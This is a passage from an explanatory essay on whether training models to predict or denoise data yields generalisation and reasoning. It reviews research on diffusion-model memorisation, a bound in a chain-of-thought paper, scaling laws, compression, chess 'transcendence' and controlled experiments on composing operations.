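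Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, point out that a diffusion model that fits its training set completely generates nothing new. A classifier, by contrast, can fit every label in its training set and still do well on new inputs. They separate novelty, the absence of copying, from fidelity, which is how well the outputs match the true distribution. Pure noise, for example, has perfect novelty but no fidelity. The question is how a network that falls short of its training objective can produce outputs with both.

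### Where new images come from

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) split a collection of celebrity photographs into two sets with no images in common and trained one network on each. They then started both from the same noise. With up to 100 training images each, the networks produced near-copies of images in their own sets. With 1,000, the outputs resembled distorted training images. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that no longer resembled any image in either training set.

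The two networks had no training images in common, so they could not have agreed by memorisation alone. They must have learned something about faces in general, or at least about faces in this collection. But two networks of the same design could also make the same mistake. Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested accuracy separately, on artificial images for which they could estimate how well an ideal denoiser would do. The networks were nearly optimal on images with smooth regions and smooth outlines. On some simpler families of images, they kept patterns that an ideal denoiser would have removed, so the bias that helps with photographs can reduce accuracy on other images.

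Kamb and Ganguli explain the new images in more detail for convolutional networks, which pass the same small filters over every part of a picture. This design imposes two constraints. Locality means that each output pixel depends only on the pixels near it, and equivariance means that if the input moves to the left, so does the output. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best denoiser that satisfies both constraints. Its formula is almost the same as the one above, but it averages over small patches of the training images instead of whole images. Different parts of a new picture can therefore come from different training images, forming a mosaic in which neighbouring patches fit together.

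The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. A perfect model would generate only these two. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the local model can produce any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the same colour as most of its patch. Stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition, as do a vast number of other patterns.

The theory also predicts individual images. Given the same starting noise, the formula and a trained network produced very similar images. For the networks that matched best, the median r² (a measure of agreement, where 1 is a perfect match) was about 0.9 or higher on each of four standard image sets. The median was 0.77 for a network that also used attention, which links distant parts of an image, compared with 0.48 for a model that only copied whole training images.

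When trained on pictures of clothes, the networks sometimes produced trousers with three legs, an error the formula predicted. In the last stages of denoising, each pixel depends on a neighbourhood less than about five pixels wide, so nothing in the calculation keeps track of how many legs there are. The word-pair model is local too, which is why it can produce "the cat sat on the dog sat on the rug".

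These results show that a model trained to match data can do more than reproduce it, but they do not show that the model reasons. A patch mosaic is recombination, in the sense used earlier for text, and a critic could accept all of Kamb and Ganguli's findings and still say that the network has no concept of trousers. Attention seems to help, since the network that had it often turned the mosaic into a coherent object, but Kamb and Ganguli leave a full theory of how attention does this to future work.

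Small changes in a network's design can determine whether it copies its training images or generates new ones. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained several versions of one network on the same 1,000 faces. The standard version, which shrinks the image three times before enlarging it again, generated fairly realistic new faces. With four shrinking steps the network mostly copied, and with two it produced badly distorted pictures. With fewer channels, which are the parallel sets of features that the network calculates, the faces lost their sharpness. Lukoianov and colleagues attribute creativity to the statistics of the data, but Levine and Weiss argue that statistics alone cannot explain these differences, because every version was trained on the same data. They argue that locality, another proposed explanation, cannot explain them either,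 because some versions depended on equally large areas of the image and still gave very different results. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only if its inductive bias matches the distribution it is supposed to learn.

Whether a network copies its training data also depends on how long it is trained. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that networks trained on a standard set of small photographs at first improved on both training and test images, and began to copy only later. The number of training steps before copying began was roughly proportional to the number of training images. Marion and Wu think this largely explains why big image generators do not memorise, since developers using a very large dataset stop training long before copying would start. In their own experiments, larger networks began to copy sooner but also produced better images before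 that point. They think the main open question is what a network learns before it starts copying.

One possible answer is that the rule behind the data is often simpler than the sample. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a compact network can represent the denoiser for the true distribution, while the denoiser that reproduces the sample requires a network that grows with the number of examples. The table of sums and the 200 column cases differ in the same way. A network too small for the table, or not trained long enough to build it, can still have room for the rule.

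### What the total variation bound establishes

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* has a theorem that seems to support the critics. The paper hypothesises that a model's chain of thought works only to the extent that the test problems resemble the training data, and it offers the theorem as the theoretical foundation for this view. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

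test risk ≤ training risk + 2B × TV + B × √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Risk here means average loss, and B is the largest possible loss on a single example. TV is the total variation distance, the most that the probability of any set of outcomes can differ between the training and test distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

This is an upper bound on the test risk, so a large value does not mean that the model will do badly. Sums of 20-digit numbers and sums of 21-digit numbers do not overlap, so TV is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B. No loss can exceed B, so the inequality holds for any model, including one that adds every column and gets all the longer sums right and one that adds only 20 columns and gets them all wrong. The bound is already uninformative when TV reaches 1/2. Proving that models must fail would require a lower bound on the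 test risk.

The paper's second theorem does predict failure. It states that the probability of a correct chain of thought falls exponentially as the number of novel elements in a problem grows. But the proof assumes that each novel letter, operation or combination of operations multiplies the probability of success by a factor below 1. This builds the conclusion into the premises, because a model that had learned a general rule would have factors close to 1, and the question is how close they are.

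The proof of the first theorem also has a gap. The theorem's last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. The losses on the training examples are independent if the model is fixed before the examples are drawn. Here the model is fitted to those same examples, which the proof does not account for.

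Suppose the table of remembered sums stores 10,000 random sums of 20-digit numbers, answers 0 to everything else, and incurs a loss of 1 for each wrong answer. Its training risk is 0, and if the test sums come from the same distribution, TV is also 0. With δ at 0.05, the formula then puts the test error at no more than 1.2%, but the table gets almost every new sum wrong. The printed bound is therefore false in general for models that learn from the sample, and the paper applies it to such models.

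The standard fix is to add a term for the number of rules the learner could have chosen. If there are M of them, log(1/δ) becomes log M + log(1/δ). If the learner can choose any rule that works column by column, each of the 200 cases can have any of 20 results (ten digits, with or without a carry), so M is 20²⁰⁰ and log M is about 599. If one of these rules fits a million random sums perfectly, then with 95% confidence it will be wrong on at most 1.7% of new sums from the same distribution. For a table with a separate entry for each of the 8.1 × 10³⁹ pairs, log M is so large that the bound guarantees nothing. The revised theorem therefore gives useful guarantees for learners that choose among a limited set of short rules, but none about 21-digit numbers.

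In the paper's experiments, models trained on letter puzzles did very badly on unfamiliar ones. These results are evidence about those models and have to be judged separately from the points above.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Critics often object that a neural network can only interpolate between its training examples, not extrapolate beyond them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, tested this claim using the usual geometric definition, in which a new point counts as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training examples and as extrapolation otherwise. The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains all the examples. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

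With many dimensions, almost every new point is outside the hull of the examples. In 500 dimensions, more than 99% of a ball's volume is in the outermost 1% of its radius, and a sample leaves most of that shell uncovered. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball of d dimensions. As d grows, a new point will almost certainly be outside the hull unless the number of examples exceeds roughly 2^(d/2) / d. For d = 100, this is about 10¹³. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, for which the formula gives about 10⁴⁵⁹.

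Photographs are not spread evenly through a ball, so the researchers also tested real ones. They took a trained image classifier's internal representations of a million training pictures and selected some of the 512 dimensions at random. About 90% of the test pictures were inside the hull of the training pictures with 10 dimensions, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Classifiers of this kind do well on such test pictures. Under the geometric definition, a successful image classifier therefore extrapolates nearly all the time, and the claim that networks can only interpolate is false.

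This result gives little evidence that neural networks can handle unfamiliar kinds of problem, because the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures. It mainly shows that the definition is poor. If training points lie around a circle and a new point falls on the circle between two of them, most people would call this interpolation, but the new point is outside the polygon that the training points form. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) similarly calls the hull useless when there are more dimensions than data points.

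The definition also fails for problems inside the hull. Each sum of two 20-digit numbers can be plotted as a point on a plane, with one number on each axis. The hull of 5,000 random sums covers more than 99% of the possible pairs, so nearly every new sum counts as interpolation. A table of memorized sums still gets nearly all of the new ones wrong, while the addition method taught in school gets them all right. Whether a problem is inside the hull therefore doesn't determine whether it is easy or whether solving it takes a rule.

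Balestriero and colleagues call for definitions that better reflect how well models generalise, but they do not propose any. Until someone does, "interpolation", like "out-of-distribution", means little unless the speaker specifies what has changed between training and test.

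## Why do advocates of scaling expect prediction to produce reasoning?

A model trained to match data can learn a rule, but the loss doesn't guarantee that it will. Advocates of scaling expect a large enough network, trained on enough text, to learn in practice the rules people use to reason. They argue from what good prediction requires, from the record of ever larger models, and from cases in which a model outdid the people it learned from.

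### Naming the murderer

In March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever argued that predicting the next word more accurately means understanding the text better. His example, in Thompson's transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), was a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to name the culprit, and the next word to predict is that name. Sutskever described text as a projection of the world, and said that a network that predicts it accurately learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". When his interviewer, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, asked whether this would include reasoning, Sutskever said further improvement was fairly likely, but conceded that reasoning lagged behind the network's other abilities.

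A month later, Yudkowsky (2023), who writes about the dangers of AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the line "8051, 83, 97" only had to multiply 83 by 97, but a model that has read only "8051" has to factorise it to predict the rest. Likewise, scientists write a results section after doing the experiment, but a model that predicts the section has to anticipate what they found. Someone who can predict exactly which errors you will make also need not be as error-prone as you are.

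AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* repeats this argument to answer critics who assume that a model trained on human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. The loss would keep falling as the model's abilities rose past the human level, so the training objective does not limit the model to human ability.

But the argument describes what a perfect predictor would have to do, and real networks are not perfect predictors. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT will obviously fail to factorise the product of two large primes. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this on an ordinary computer when the primes have 300 digits, and more examples would not help. One reader of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* commented that, in general, the minimum of a loss function is little guide to the loss a particular system can reach. Yudkowsky also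 notes that an author may spend hours on a passage, while the network gets only a fixed number of layers to predict each token. This makes the task harder, as he says, but it also makes the network less likely to succeed by reasoning.

A network can also lower its loss in easier ways than reasoning. Suppose the novel has ten suspects. A model that assigns them equal probability gives the right name 1/10, which adds 2.30 to the total loss for the novel. Learning that novelists like to surprise their readers might raise the probability to 0.3 and reduce the loss by 1.10. Working through the clues might then raise it to 0.9 and reduce the loss by another 1.10. But if the novel has 5,000 commas, making each of them 1% more probable would reduce the loss by about 50. Gradient descent is therefore likely to improve the model's punctuation long before its ability to infer the culprit from clues.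 The model may also be able to predict the name without the clues because its training data included a review that reveals the ending.

Advocates can reply that once a network handles punctuation and genre well, it can improve further only on the harder words. Many texts besides detective novels contain words that someone had to work out, such as mathematical solutions and computer programs. This is plausible, but it leaves open how large a network would have to be, and whether its remaining improvements would come from reasoning or from memorising more facts.

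Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a related defence by comparing the model with the brain. It cites predictive coding, the neuroscientific theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting itself. If the theory is right, people learned to reason partly by predicting, so "it only predicts" is a poor argument that a system cannot reason. The comparison shows at most that prediction can contribute to intelligence, because evolution also shaped the brain's structure, and people act on the world as well as read about it.

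### Prediction as compression

Sutskever made another argument in his 2023 talk, that a network must extract the hidden regularities in its data to compress that data very well. The link between prediction and compression is exact. A compressor saves space by giving likely texts short codes and unlikely texts long ones. The ideal code for a text of probability p is −log₂ p bits long.

Starting from "the", the word-pair model of the cat and the dog gave "the cat sat on the rug" a probability of 1/16, so the ideal code has −log₂(1/16) = 4 bits. A method called arithmetic coding finds this code by repeatedly dividing the interval from 0 to 1:

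1. The possible next words are "cat", "mat", "dog" and "rug", and in that order each gets a quarter of the interval. "Cat" therefore narrows it to the range from 0 to 1/4.
2. "Sat", "on" and "the" each had a probability of 1, so they change nothing and cost nothing.
3. "Rug" selects the last quarter of what remains, from 3/16 to 1/4.
4. In binary, every number from 3/16 up to 1/4 begins 0.0011, so the code is 0011.

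A receiver with the same model can reverse these steps to recover the sentence, which would take 176 bits at eight bits per character. The average code length is the cross-entropy loss in bits, so training a model to lower its loss is the same as training it to compress.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tested how far this ability extends. They used Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on text from websites and books. For comparison, the researchers also trained small transformers on Wikipedia alone. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original:

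| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, for general use | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG, for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC, for audio | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, although it could use only 2,048 bytes at a time. The figures in the paper's abstract are even better, at 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. Delétang and colleagues attribute Chinchilla's performance to in-context learning from the earlier part of each chunk. They think it possible but unlikely that its training data included some images or sounds encoded as text on websites.

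The small transformer compressed Wikipedia far better than gzip did, but it more than doubled the size of the images and the speech. So a model that compresses one kind of data well may not compress another kind well. Chinchilla did better, which could be because it was larger or because its training data was more varied. Compressing a photograph also takes little reasoning, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

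Chinchilla's percentages also leave out the size of the model itself. Its parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so a receiver without them would need about 140 times as much data as the original file. Delétang and colleagues mention a scheme that avoids sending the parameters, though it required too much computation for their models. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained network. The sender encodes each batch of text using the network's current predictions, and both then train their copies on that batch. The message contains the training program and the encoded text. The length of the encoded text is the network's total loss on the batches, measured on each batch before training on it. Memorising a batch shortens later codes only if some of its text recurs, so a short message is evidence that the network has found real regularities.

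Even so, these regularities may not hold for other data. For example, a rule that adds every column and a rule that adds only the last 20 columns compress sums of 20-digit numbers to the same length, but only the first rule works for longer numbers.

In theory, a preference for short programs would help a predictor choose between rules. The Solomonoff predictor, which Delétang and colleagues describe as the ideal, combines the predictions of every possible program and gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A program that is 10 bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times as much weight. If a program that adds every column is shorter than one that adds only 20, the Solomonoff predictor would predict the right answer for longer sums too. But no computer can run this predictor exactly, and whether a real network favors short rules depends on its inductive bias.

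### The record of scale

Many advocates rely less on theory than on the history of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of work in the field. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had tried to build in human knowledge. This helped at first, but search and learning, general methods that could use growing computing power, eventually worked better. The essay became a standard argument for scaling language models, though Sutton is sceptical of them. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that they learn from what people have written and not from their own experience.

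Researchers then measured what scale bought. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. As long as there was enough data, each doubling of the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that includes both the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

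L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 estimates the entropy of the text. The other two terms, one for having too few parameters and one for having too little data, together estimate the KL divergence. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla used about the same computing power but had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers had been making models too large for the amount of data they used. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) later refitted the formula and obtained different constants, but its general form has held up.

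The formula made investment in larger models much less risky, because developers could predict a model's loss before paying to train it. It is harder to tell from the loss how well a model will reason, because the loss is an average over all tokens, and a token that depends on a difficult deduction has the same weight as a comma. A model with 100 times Chinchilla's parameters and 100 times its data would need about 10,000 times the computing power. The formula predicts a loss of 1.75 for such a model, but does not show what it could do that Chinchilla could not.

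Scaling laws describe loss on new text that resembles the training text. Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on other sources, such as books and Wikipedia, and found that the loss there fell as the loss on the training distribution fell. This is evidence that the improvement carries over to other ordinary English, but the tests did not measure how the models would do on kinds of problems that nobody had written about.

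For a time, some researchers thought that scale produced sudden new abilities as well as a steadily falling loss. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it, larger models had it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right, but performance rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. This suggested to advocates that further scaling might produce reasoning even if current models showed little sign of it.

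Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose that an answer has ten digits and earns credit only if all of them are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability q¹⁰:

| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
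|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady improvement on each digit therefore looks like a sudden leap when only whole answers count. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that some of the leaps disappeared when they gave partial credit, and they produced similar leaps in image models by choosing a strict enough measure. Strict scoring can still be the right choice, because an accountant has little use for an almost correct sum. But whether the score jumps or rises smoothly is only weak evidence of whether the network has acquired a new mechanism, since strict scoring can turn steady improvement into a jump, and a network could learn the rule for carrying digits gradually.

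### Outplaying the teachers

While Sutskever was still at OpenAI, Patel suggested to him that next-token prediction could match human performance but perhaps not surpass it. Sutskever disagreed. He argued that a sufficiently capable model, if asked what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, might extrapolate the answer from what it had learned about ordinary people, even if no such person existed. This argument assumes that the model can extrapolate well, which critics dispute.

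*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with chess. The researchers trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in written records of human games from the website Lichess. The networks received the moves and the result, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each training set contained only games by players rated up to a certain limit. The researchers then estimated each network's rating by playing it against the chess program Stockfish.

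When the limit was 1000, the network reached a rating of about 1450 to 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. A rating lead of 450 corresponds to scoring about 93% of the points in a match. The network also reached about 1500 when the limit was 1300, but with a limit of 1500 it was no better than the best players in its data.

The low temperature was essential. A network that has learned its data perfectly plays each move as often as the players did in the same position, so at temperature 1 its results are an average of theirs, and an average cannot beat the best of them. Lowering the temperature turns the average into something like a majority vote, which filters out the players' random blunders. For example, if a position has one good move and six bad ones, and every player finds the good move 40% of the time and otherwise picks a bad one at random, the network gives the good move a probability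 of 0.4 and each bad move 0.1. It plays the good move 40% of the time at temperature 1, 73% at temperature 0.5, and almost always at a temperature near zero.

The measurements fit this explanation. For the network with a limit of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 increased the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Most of the benefit seems to have come from avoiding blunders at a few critical moments.

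This works only if people make different mistakes. If 50% of players fell into the same trap and 40% found the good move, the network would fall into the trap almost every time at low temperature and do worse than the players. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a lack of variety explains the result with a rating limit of 1500. They found that moves in common positions varied less in that dataset than in the other two. They say, roughly, that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000.

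Zhang and colleagues' theory also assumes that the players have already faced every position in the test. In real chess, most positions after about the sixteenth move occur only once in the data, so the network cannot take a majority vote among moves played in the same position. It has to draw on moves from different positions that it treats as similar. The voting explanation assumes this generalisation but does not explain it. Zhang and colleagues state that they have evidence of error removal but not of new abstract reasoning.

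*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect skill denoising and reproduces it with facts about fictional people and places. The researchers simulated 100 experts, each of whom had only 20% of the facts right, and trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. At temperature zero, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. The experts' errors were random and scattered over many wrong answers, so the right answer was usually the most common one. The paper notes, however, that real people often share misconceptions.

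A model can also surpass each of its sources through skill selection. Lawyers write more about law than other people do, and cryptographers write more about cryptography, so a model that predicts what people write on each subject will tend to repeat those who know it best. It can then outperform any one person across all subjects taken together, even if it only gives answers that someone in the data already knew.

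Skill generalisation requires a model to combine knowledge that no single expert has. One expert might know where a composer was born, and another which river runs through that town. Neither could say which river runs through the composer's birthplace, but a model that has learned from both could. Abreu and colleagues argue that a learner with a bias towards simple solutions may acquire this ability, because a general way of combining facts is simpler than a list of every combination. To show that prediction leads to reasoning, advocates need examples of this kind. A chess rating or a score on a broad knowledge test is not enough unless generalisation can be distinguished from the effects of error removal and broad training data.

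### Where advocates stand in 2025 and 2026

Sutskever has become less confident in scale. The blog New Savanna quotes him as telling a machine-learning conference in December 2024 that "pre-training as we know it will end". In a November 2025 interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, he called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to about 2025 an age of scaling. He said the field was now returning to research, but with much bigger computers. The supply of pretraining data is finite, and he did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

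Sutskever thought the most fundamental problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and probably has the better career. He also cited how quickly teenagers learn to drive, though he acknowledged that evolution may have given people a head start in vision and movement. Evolution can hardly have prepared people for mathematics or coding, so their ability to learn these made him suspect that they simply have a better way of learning. He would not describe his own ideas for achieving it.

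Sutskever had a commercial interest in this conclusion, because his new company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion to pursue such research. He was also speaking about the models of 2025. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reported on the interview and two days later added his clarification that scaling would continue to bring improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing.

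Sutskever's new position is compatible with the detective story, because a network could learn to reason by predicting text and still need far more examples than a person does. But if intelligence means acquiring new skills efficiently, as Chollet defines it, needing so many examples is a serious shortcoming. Sutskever's new position also brings him closer to critics such as LeCun and Marcus, who have long said that scale alone would not be enough.

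Others still expect scaling to provide most or all of the progress AI needs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that spending more brings continuous and predictable gains. On that view, progress can continue, but each equal gain requires several times the resources of the one before. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017, that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients, chiefly computing power, plenty of good and varied data, and an objective that can keep scaling.

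Amodei counts reinforcement learning as such an objective alongside prediction, so "scaling" now covers more than it did when Kaplan and Hoffmann fitted their curves. If a model trained in both ways solves a new kind of problem, Amodei can credit scale, while Marcus can credit the addition of a new idea. The detective story and the compression argument are about prediction alone, so testing them requires a model trained only to predict.

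## What happens when researchers control the training data?

To find out what prediction alone can teach, researchers need to know what is in the training data. They usually don't know this for a model trained on trillions of tokens of web text. Such a model may succeed on a test because the test items were in its training data (contamination), and when it fails, nobody can tell which missing data would have helped. Researchers can avoid both problems by generating a dataset themselves and training a network on it from scratch. They can then check every test item against the training set, or change one property of the data and train again to see what effect the change has.

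Controlling the training data makes experiments less realistic. The networks are usually small, the data are strings of letters or simulated balls, and the networks have no other knowledge to draw on. If varied data leads networks to learn general rules, an experiment with very uniform data may also remove the cause of the ability being tested. Some researchers compromise by fine-tuning a pretrained model, which means training it further on data they control. This makes the model more realistic, but its pretraining data are again unknown.

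### Learning to jump twice

Lake and Baroni (2018) set the pattern for these studies in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They generated 20,910 commands in a tiny subset of English and paired each with a sequence of actions, such as "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP. They then trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time, to translate commands into actions. When they held out a random fifth of the commands from training, the networks translated 99.8% of those commands correctly.

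In a second test, "jump" appeared in training only on its own, while words such as "walk" and "run" also appeared in longer commands. On commands such as "jump twice", the networks now scored about 1%. But they scored 90% when "turn left" was the command shown only on its own. Commands such as "walk left" also require turning left, so the networks had already produced that action in many sequences. How well they combined familiar parts therefore depended heavily on where those parts had appeared in training.

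### Two operations on strings of letters

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* describes a similar test for transformers that write a chain of thought. Researchers at Arizona State University trained networks with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters on the two operations from the earlier example. The shift moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet (APPLE becomes NCCYR), and the rotation moves the first letter to the end (APPLE becomes PPLEA). A typical problem gives a string of four letters and two operations. The network writes the result of the first operation, then the remaining operation, then the answer.

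The networks got 100% of the chains right when the combination of operations was in the training data, 0.01% when the combination was new but the operations were familiar, and 0% when one or both operations were new. The 0% result is little evidence about reasoning, because nothing in the data shows what an unfamiliar operation symbol means.

The result for familiar operations is more informative, and even the 0.01% seems to be luck. The paper attributes the few successes to strings such as ANAN, for which the shift and the rotation give the same result. There are 26 such strings among the 456,976 possible strings of four letters, or 0.006%, which rounds to the reported score. A closer look at the chains shows what went wrong:

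| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Intermediate string right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift–shift, shift–rotate, rotate–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Shift–rotate, rotate–shift, rotate–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Shift–rotate | Rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, every training problem that began with a shift continued with a rotation, so a network could ignore the second instruction after a shift without increasing its training loss. The first row has the same gap with the operations swapped. The networks carried out the first step correctly, then applied the operation that had always followed it in training instead of the one they were given. This is still a real failure of compositional generalisation, because a person would probably have read the second instruction anyway.

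In the last two rows, the networks carried out the operations in the order they had learned, regardless of the order given in the problem. Their final answers were right only because the order of these two operations does not affect the result. A test that checked only the answers would have given the networks a perfect score. When the researchers paired the rotation with a reversal of the string, where order matters, the networks scored zero.

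The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on data that included a few examples of the missing combination. About 15 such examples in every 100,000 were enough to restore performance. If the fine-tuning set had one problem for each four-letter string, that would be about 69 examples. So few examples could not have taught a network the answers for all the other strings, so it must have reused what it had already learned about the operations. The paper calls fine-tuning a patch that slightly enlarges the range of familiar problems. That is fair, but the small number of examples needed suggests that the networks lacked very little.

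Changes in length caused similar failures. Networks trained only on strings of four letters scored 0% on strings of three or five. Given IGLLQ, with instructions to shift and then rotate, one network answered TYYV instead of TYYDV. Networks trained on the letters A to M also failed on strings made of N to Z. A network may have no way to infer how an unseen letter shifts, but rotation works the same way for any letters. This failure resembles Marcus's example of a network that was trained on even binary numbers and could not copy odd ones.

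Neither larger networks nor pretraining fixed this. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on about three million examples, counting repeats. Both models got every familiar combination right, but on problems with the new combination, LLaMA3-8B solved only 8.5% and Qwen3-14B only 0.01%. The paper concludes that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. The experiments support this for models trained on a few rigid patterns, but a different dataset gives a very different result.

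### Composing steps learned separately

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on five operations: reverse, substitute, duplicate, deduplicate and rotate. The strings consisted of six Greek letters. At each step, the model wrote out the current string and the list of operations still to do. The training sets were small, each containing about 5,000 individual steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new problems:

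| Training data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, written out | 92 | 63 | 36 | 22 |
| Three-step chains, written out | 99 | 96 | 89 | 79 |
| Three- and five-step chains, written out | 100 | 98 | 94 | 90 |
| Three-step problems, answers only | 76 | 30 | 11 | 5 |

The first row shows that the model could combine steps it had practised only separately, though not reliably in long chains. Liang and colleagues also repeated the "jump" test by leaving one operation out of all the multi-step training examples but keeping it in the single-step ones. The model then solved 67% to 87% of nine-step problems, depending on which operation was left out. If the operations in the test problems are chosen at random, about 87% of the problems include the omitted operation, so the model must have solved many of those.

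Liang and colleagues also prove why this can work. Suppose the final answer is wrong. Then some step was the first to go wrong, and every step before it was right, so the model made that first error on a correct intermediate string. The probability of a wrong answer after T steps is therefore no more than the sum of the error probabilities of the individual steps on correct strings:

P(wrong answer) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T

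If each step goes wrong 1% of the time, at most 9% of nine-step answers will be wrong. The published theorem is stated in terms of loss, so it includes a constant to convert loss into errors. If the token the model rates most likely is wrong, the model gave the right token a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss on that token is at least log 2, or about 0.69.

The guarantee depends on how well the model handles the steps that arise in long problems. If errors were independent and never corrected, the second row of the table would imply an error rate of about 0.2% per step in three-step problems and 2.5% in nine-step problems. Individual steps therefore seem to get harder in longer chains. One likely reason is that a nine-step problem begins with a longer list of remaining operations than any in the training data. Training on single steps does not cover everything the model has to do in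 a chain.

### Why two similar tests gave opposite results

The most important difference is probably whether the training data required the model to use its instructions. The letter-shift experiment had only four combinations of two operations, and removing one made the second operation predictable from the first. With five operations in many orders, the model could not predict the next operation this way. The theorem is also consistent with the earlier failure, because the training data lacked one of the necessary steps. The network had never had to copy a second shift from the instructions after a first shift.

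The two datasets also presented the operations differently. In the test of new combinations, the letter-shift networks trained only on two-step chains, whereas Liang and colleagues included single steps. Their written format also listed the current string and the remaining operations at each step. When they removed both, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%. The format therefore helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy stayed far above zero.

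Pretraining may also have helped, since Qwen3-4B's pretraining data almost certainly included many lists and instructions. But Qwen3-14B, from the same family, scored 0.01% after training on the letter-shift data, so pretraining alone was not enough. No experiment has yet varied each of these factors separately within the same task.

### When a rule is cheaper than a shortcut

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* studies more directly when a network learns a rule. As described earlier, its networks had to apply a pattern after the usual links between tokens and roles had been reversed. Each problem consists of one complete example of the pattern ABA or ABB and the first two tokens of a second example. After "cat dog cat, sun hat", the answer is "sun", and after "cat dog dog, sun hat", it is "hat".

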